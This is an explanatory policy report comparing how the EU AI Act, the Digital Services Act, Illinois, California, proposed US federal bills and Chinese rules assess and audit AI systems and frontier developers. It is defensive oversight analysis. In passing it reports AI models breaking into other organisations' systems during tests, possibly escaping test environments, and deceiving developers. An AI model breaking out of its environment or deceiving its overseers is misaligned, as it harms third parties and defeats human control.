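Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment, and the answer depends on what the system is for.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and most other stand-alone uses | The provider (Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body (Annex VII) | 2 December 2027 |
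| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever checks the product under existing product law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The provider's own assessment, set out in Annex VI, is called "internal control". The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the AI system's technical documentation against the rules, such as those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

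The same company therefore writes the documents and assesses them. The Act doesn't require the assessors to be separate from the people who built the product, so the procedure can fall short even of what banks call an internal audit.

A notified body is a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Under Annex VII, it reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can see the data used to train and test the system. It runs its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can ask for the trained model, including the parameters, only after it has tried every other reasonable way to verify compliance. After issuing a certificate, it audits the provider periodically. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. This arrangement failed badly when a certified French manufacturer filled breast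 implants with industrial silicone. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The late standards matter most for biometrics. Until there is a recognised standard, a company that sells face recognition must have a notified body assess its system. Once the standards exist and the company follows them in full, it can do the assessment itself. Outsiders will therefore probably examine a smaller share of stand-alone systems before sale as the standards arrive.

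For AI in regulated products, the Act adds its requirements to an existing assessment, but only where product law already requires an outside assessment and the AI is the product or a safety component of it. For example, the notified body that assesses software for finding tumours in scans as a medical device would also consider the AI requirements.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, which now has to be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This leaves out AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or helping the user. The provider determines the intended purpose, so whether a component qualifies depends largely on how the provider describes its own product. The Commission can also exempt products from individual AI Act requirements if their own safety laws protect people equally well.

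### The CV-screening tool goes on sale

The software firm behind the CV tool first works out whether its product is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. The CV tool profiles people by ranking them using their personal data, so the firm can't use this exception.

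The firm then sets up its quality management, writes the technical documentation, examines its data for bias and completes the internal control procedure. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in an EU database. It can then sell the tool in all 27 member states without having it examined by an outsider.

In New York, by contrast, an independent auditor has to test the tool for bias, but for little else. The EU's requirements are much broader, but the firm assesses its own compliance. The Act also sets no limit on the gap between men's and women's scores, so the firm has to choose a measure and a pass mark unless a future standard supplies them.

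The Omnibus makes it easier to test for racial bias, which usually requires data on applicants' ethnicity. EU law protects such data strictly, but the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amended law extends this permission to deployers, so a German employer could find out how the tool treats applicants from ethnic minorities, though it isn't obliged to.

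The firm also has to vouch for a product whose most complicated part was made by another company. The US developer of the general-purpose model must give the firm documentation, and if it doesn't, the firm can report it through a channel the AI Office has set up. But the AI Office supervises the developer while a national authority supervises the firm, so a fault that carries over from the model into the ranking formula involves two supervisors. The Omnibus avoids this split when one company makes both the model and the product. If the developer sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both.

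The firm needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification, so most of its weekly changes to the scoring formula probably won't require one. A tool already on sale when the rules start to apply in December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives the firm a reason to launch before then.

Lawmakers chose to rely on providers because, according to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while stand-alone AI systems carry different kinds of risk. The recitals therefore call for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A notified body that certifies lifts, for example, has no particular expertise in hiring. Requiring a notified body's approval for every high-risk system would also create a queue, and the EU has already had trouble getting the certifiers ready. National authorities can fine providers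 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for falsely declaring compliance, but how much this deters them depends on how likely they are to be checked.

### What national authorities may demand afterwards

The power to inspect lies with the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on the EU market. Article 74 entitles them to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test it. Where appropriate, they can get this access remotely.

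Source code is harder to obtain. The authority has to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks it can make with the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

Suppose a German authority suspects that the CV tool ranks women too low. It would start with the firm's own bias tests and the training data, and might run pairs of CVs through the tool that differ only in the applicant's sex. If women ranked lower and the documents didn't explain why, the authority could ask for the code and find the line in the scoring formula that marks people down for career breaks. Here the conditions protect trade secrets without hindering the investigation much, because the authority would run the tests first anyway. They would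 be more harmful in an urgent case, where a provider could delay the investigation for weeks by arguing about whether the authority had exhausted its other options.

One national investigation can take an AI tool off the market in all 27 EU countries. An authority that finds a breach can order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days. It informs the other member states and the Commission. If nobody objects within three months, the other countries have to act against the tool as well. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the order was justified.

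Something still has to prompt the investigation, and the Act helps a little with this. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in the decision. But to learn how the tool scored everyone else, the applicant has to persuade the authority to request that information.

### The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models

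The EU has given the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models to a single body, the AI Office, which has been able to use it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The claim about biological weapons falls under these extra duties.

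*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents the office's powers as a sequence of increasing severity. Under Article 91, the office can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*).

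Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model itself if the information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt an evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or in the worst case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing information or access, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

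The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) made clear only in July how deep an evaluation can go. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and can inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. It can ask for every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not put technical obstacles in the way, and may have to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

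On paper, no auditor can demand more than this from a frontier developer. An evaluator checking the claim about biological weapons could test the internal version that lacks the public filters, look for dangerous knowledge inside the model, and withhold the test questions so that the developer can't train the model on them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel. Before appointing an expert, it has to consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with AI providers, and any contracts with them over at least the past 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out. A stricter rule would have protected independence better but might have excluded most of the few people able to do the job, since many of them have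 tested models for developers. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. However, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the provider appears to have broken the law and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety.

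The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", which are private discussions with providers, as its first choice for assessing compliance, with its formal powers in reserve. This makes sense while both sides are still learning what the rules require, and a company may admit more in a conversation than in a letter drafted by its lawyers. But outsiders can't tell whether a dialogue led to a repaired safeguard or only a vague assurance. Christoph expects developers to conclude that the AI Office doesn't want a confrontation if the early dialogues produce only assurances.

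### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator. That expectation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that describes one way to comply. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed by May 2026. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and can expect more questions.

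Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter commit to having independent outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer must give them enough access, information and time.

A developer is exempt from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

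The exception for a failed search for evaluators is reasonable when so few people can do the work. But it also rewards a developer for offering terms that good evaluators will refuse. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the developer's call for evaluators and the replies.

Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who responsibly publish their findings.

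The Code therefore gives outside evaluators a more clearly defined role than the White House Accord, because it addresses who qualifies and what they may see. But the developer still chooses them, and they evaluate a model's risks, while the AI Office judges whether the developer has complied with the Code or the Act.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

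*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission asked these companies about copyright, and they included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the questions about security went only to some developers of the most advanced models.

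The security questions covered how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These are questions for a process audit. From the answers, the office would learn whether a developer gives external evaluators access, but not whether its safeguards work.

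Euractiv reports that if a company ignores such a request, the Commission has to issue a second one, and can fine the company if it doesn't answer that either.

The office had reason to ask about security because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

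In October, Virkkunen revealed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent them because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies on 6 December, and cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of that month.

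In about seven weeks, the office has moved from general questions to two named companies. Fortune (2026) says it was adding 38 people this summer. All the steps made public so far have been exchanges of documents. The office has not yet used the deep access that the July regulation allows, and whether a developer will hand over its weights or go to court won't be known until the first evaluation.

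### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act lets the AI Office decide when to examine a developer. By contrast, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks it creates for society.

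Under the law, a firm may not audit a platform if it has sold that platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The firm must rate the platform's compliance as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommend fixes for any faults. The platform then has a month to say which fixes it will carry out and to justify rejecting any others. The reports become public, with confidential parts removed. The White House Accord imposes no such duty.

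The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors found that the platforms met most of the obligations examined, but recorded breaches of individual duties. They gave no conclusion on some matters that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about some of the most disputed questions, and a "positive" verdict is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems.

*The argument for holistic AI audits* describes the audits that EU law requires of platforms as governance audits, which, unlike New York's bias audits, needn't test what a platform's systems produce. An auditor could confirm that a platform has a sensible procedure for keeping harmful videos away from children without finding out how many such videos children see. New York's audits test results but can miss how an employer arrived at them. An employer could adjust the scores of different groups until they looked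 equal, which is illegal under US civil rights law, and an auditor who saw only the results would find nothing wrong. Combining the two approaches would close both gaps but cost more.

Public investigators still work alongside the yearly audits. The Commission opened its first proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect, before any auditor had reported. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. A yearly audit is too slow for an event like that, but is better suited to duties that draw no complaints, which an authority with a small staff would otherwise never check.

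The EU could also have required frontier developers to pay for yearly audits, which would have given it a regular report on every developer, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Under the present rules, a developer that signs the Code brings in outside evaluators when it releases a riskier model, and the AI Office looks into the developer when the office has the time and a reason to.

### The EU as an international auditor

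The Commission is the closest thing to an international auditor with binding powers. Twenty-seven states have agreed to let it examine general-purpose models, receive the findings and punish providers, and it can impose fines without any national government's approval.

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The United States never agreed to let Brussels inspect its developers, but the developers accept inspection because they want to sell in Europe. In effect, the EU already applies the trade pressure that Trager and colleagues want for their international organisation, but to companies instead of states.

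For the same reason, the EU's powers are weakest where a developer doesn't need the European market. The EU can fine a company and ban its model, but it can't send officers into a data centre in Texas to copy the weights. A developer could keep its most capable model out of Europe or use it only for its own research. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses that a treaty between rival powers would most need to cover.

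The July incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act doesn't generally apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exempts an escape during a test. The Commission could reply that the duty to reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole development once the provider sells it in Europe, or that the same model was already on sale. If the developers' reading is accepted, the EU's auditors would have no authority over a dangerous model until its developer released it in Europe.

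EU member states must also recognise assessments made in other member states. Germany has to let in a CV-screening tool that its maker assessed in Spain, and a notified body's certificate counts in every member state. The Act allows certifiers from outside the EU to act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the Union. Mutual recognition works within the EU because the members share a law, a market and a court that can overrule both them and the Commission, none of which the United States and China share with each other.

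## How United States and Chinese law divide the work

US federal law doesn't require anyone to audit an AI developer, so the states have started to write their own rules. From 2028, Illinois will make the largest frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. California has passed laws about such auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to license them. China has binding national checks. A company there must assess a chatbot's security and file the chatbot with the government before offering it to the public. Since May 2025, detailed rules have also governed audits of how companies handle personal information.

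### Whom the Illinois law covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and its yearly independent audit is new.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to have an auditor if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> basic calculations and if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue condition spares small companies the expense, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up that trains a very powerful model before it has many customers.

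The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
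- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The claim about biological weapons is therefore exactly the kind the law is meant to cover. The law doesn't cover the CV-screening tool, however badly it treats women, because the software firm trains no frontier model and unfair rankings are not a catastrophic risk in this sense.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that grows large enough to be covered after that has 90 days to hire an auditor.

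### What the Illinois auditor checks

By 1 January 2028, each of these developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it will manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it will then apply, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

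The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the law's other publication and reporting duties. For example, a framework might promise that ten virologists will spend a month trying to get past the filters before each release. The auditor would ask for the test records and report a deviation if the developer had released a model after only a week of testing. If the framework had promised only two biology students and an afternoon, the same auditor could report full compliance. Publishing the frameworks helps a little with this problem of weak criteria, because anyone can compare one developer's promises with another's.

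The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself, so the auditor and developer have to settle between themselves whether the audit needs either. An auditor could argue that nobody can confirm a filter is running without testing it, and a developer could answer that the logs are enough.

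The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
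- the lead auditor's signature

Illinois doesn't license auditors, but it requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within those limits, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

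### What Illinois publishes and punishes

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each kind of redaction.

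The officials can ask to see the report, but the law lets the developer redact the same passages for them as for the public. This is odd, because a regulator most needs the passages that would show an attacker how to bypass a safeguard. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might still obtain it in a lawsuit.

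The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, and the 30 days start only when the report arrives. A developer could therefore hire an auditor on time and wait a long while for the result. The same is true of the White House Accord's signatories, except that only the developer would be breaking the law if it hired nobody.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the developer's own framework. A million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer covered, so the embarrassment of a published breach will probably matter more than the fine. The state can't use the law to halt a release, and private citizens can't sue under it.

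The incident rules also have a gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody might go unreported, unless it had deceived its own developer in a way that showed greatly increased risk. However, developers must send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

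Illinois lawmakers anticipated the complaint that 50 states could demand 50 audits. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for incident reports and independent audits are at least as strict as those of Illinois, and a developer can then meet the Illinois requirements by meeting the federal ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds that the Illinois definitions and thresholds are close to those of California and New York, so a developer could use much of the same paperwork in all three states.

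### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on what developers write about themselves with the independent verification that Illinois has added. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that New York's law, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and international approaches share the core idea of publishing safety frameworks.

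On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

SB 813 leaves most of the detail for later. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, it asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for verification organisations. AB 1405 bars people and firms from offering or carrying out AI audits in California unless they have registered. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified in favour of these two, calls them a licensing process. That may be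 generous, because a registry shows customers who the auditors are and lets the state exclude some of them, but a licence would normally also require a test of the auditor's competence.

On this account, neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor. California is preparing rules for auditors but does not guarantee them clients, whereas auditors in Illinois have some guaranteed clients but the state has not decided who is qualified to do the work. Each state could adopt what it lacks from the other. For example, the Illinois requirement of "demonstrated competence" would mean more if auditors could show that they met a standard from California's working groups. The groups have more than a year to write one before the first Illinois audits.

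Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how a new or existing state agency could license verification organisations, and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

None of these laws covers an employer's use of the CV tool. The clearest US audit requirement for that product is still New York City's rule that hiring tools undergo bias audits.

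### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's 2026 *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of a broader draft the two had released earlier.

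The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set three size categories for developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the same threshold as in Illinois.

| Size | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | None, but it must publish reports on new models and report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
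| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The much lower revenue threshold would cover some of the well-funded start-ups that the Illinois law misses, though one that earned $50 million or less over three years would still be exempt from the audit. The yearly audit otherwise resembles the one in Illinois, and much of the wording is identical. But the bill would give the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer would have less freedom to choose an easy test.

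For the very large developers, the bill would also have a licensed organisation judge whether the framework is good enough. The test would be whether the developer's policies, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for models that only its own staff use. The organisation would report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any faults, and the organisation another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate.

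The bill defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would therefore need to estimate both the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic and the value of everything useful it might do. Nobody has a reliable way to do this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is hard even to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. The definition also means that a model with enormous expected benefits could pass while posing a risk that most people would refuse to accept.

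To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It would lose the licence if models it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. It would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. One reason for this protection is that few firms could insure themselves against a claim for thousands of deaths. But a careless assessor would have little to fear except losing its licence, which is a weak threat while few firms hold one.

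The penalties would be much heavier than in Illinois. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that went 100 days without an auditor might owe $100 million, while Illinois could seek $1 million for a first violation. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day and lead to ten years in prison.

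Under the bill, the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. If the bill had been law in June, officials might have had to justify the restrictions on Anthropic's models in writing and give the company a hearing, instead of relying on export controls.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the proposal "a visibility bill at heart", though one backed by strong enforcement. OpenAI supports the proposal, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company could benefit if a single national audit replaced several state ones, but its support also makes it harder to argue that such audits are unworkable.

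### The bills in the Senate

Senators have put forward several other plans, which differ mainly in which part of the government would do the checking.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. A board within NIST would develop the tests that decide which models count. The bill would make the voluntary access in President Trump's June order mandatory and extend it to white-box access. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the agency would only share guidance on its findings with the developer. It could not stop a release because of what it found.

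In mid-September, senators were negotiating a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof of those steps. Developers would presumably commission audits to have that proof ready, even if the law did not mention audits.

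On 24 September, Warner and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed a bill with a safety board and penalties that grow by the day. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that day on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens. Opponents in the Senate blocked an AI bill on 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House Accord. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published another framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

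None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Attempts to override the states

Several federal plans would also override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. This seems clearly to cover the yearly audit in Illinois and most of SB 53, though Illinois might argue that its obligations are not "new" because its law came first. California's registry is more likely to survive because it regulates auditors more than developers.

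States could still regulate those who use AI, so New York City could keep its bias audits. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for the federal penalties. This is a reasonable exchange for states if the federal audit works. Illinois has already said in its law that it would accept an equivalent federal audit.

Other versions offer the states less. The two sponsors' earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The September draft in the Senate would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, published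 by ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI rules it considers burdensome. Maui Now quotes the administration's argument that a patchwork of conflicting laws would hurt American innovation, and reports that Schatz and other senators have proposed the GUARDRAILS Act to stop the order from taking effect. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its audit requirement seven months after the order was issued.

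### China: assessment and filing before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public there, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without having to comply with them.

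If a provider's service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. In practice, these rules cover most public chatbots.

The company begins the security assessment by testing itself, or hires an outside firm to do it. China's standards committee for cybersecurity published detailed instructions in 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard. They list 31 risks in five groups:

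- content that violates "core socialist values"
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of people's rights, including privacy
- answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine

The instructions also set pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and the model must answer acceptably at least 90% of the time on a sample of 1,000 or more. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The company also checks its training data, partly by having people read a random sample of at least 4,000 items.

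The company then sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with material such as its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. Officials review the file and can try the service themselves before the national office decides. The procedure is called a filing but works much like a licence, because the company isn't supposed to launch the service until the filing is complete. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. An app that only calls a model that has already been filed can use a simpler local registration.

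The algorithm filing is a separate, lighter duty under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the type of algorithm, what the service does and a self-assessment. The CAC publishes part of the filing and issues a number that the provider must display.

The CAC can also inspect a service after launch. The provider then has to explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how the algorithm works. It also has to give technical help. If the provider refuses to correct a fault, the authorities can suspend the service.

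China therefore sets the score a model needs to pass, which the EU and Illinois leave largely to companies. A clear pass mark makes the assessment easier to repeat, and requiring the regulator to act before launch keeps its review from coming too late. But the criterion mainly covers what a chatbot says, and much of it exists to keep political speech under the state's control. None of the five groups is devoted to weapons, so a pass is weak evidence that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. China's voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework* does discuss that danger, but a company can't fail a filing for ignoring the framework.

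The CAC also helps write the rules, judges companies' filings and can suspend their services. This makes enforcement quick, but it also means that a company or citizen who thinks the CAC has wrongly approved a model, or blocked one for political reasons, has few places to complain.

### China: audits of personal information

The Chinese rules that most resemble an ordinary compliance audit apply to personal information. The *Personal Information Protection Law* of 2021 requires companies to audit their own compliance regularly and allows regulators to order an outside audit. The CAC's *Measures for the Administration of Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits*, in force since 1 May 2025, set out how both kinds of audit should work. These rules aren't specific to AI, but AI companies hold a lot of personal information.

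In a routine audit, the company checks itself, using its own staff or a professional firm. An organisation that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must do this at least every two years, while smaller ones choose a reasonable interval. Any organisation that handles the information of more than a million people must put a named person in charge of the audits. The largest platforms need an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the work.

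The regulator can order a company to hire an outside firm in three situations:

- It finds serious risks, such as a severe lack of security measures.
- The company's activities could violate the rights of many people.
- A leak or similar incident affects the information of more than a million people, or sensitive information about more than 100,000.

The company pays for this audit and must give the auditing firm the support it needs. The report goes to the regulator, which can require the company to fix problems. The company must then report back within 15 working days of completing the fixes. The regulator cannot order repeated audits over the same incident or risk. This protects companies from harassment but could be a problem if the first audit was poor.

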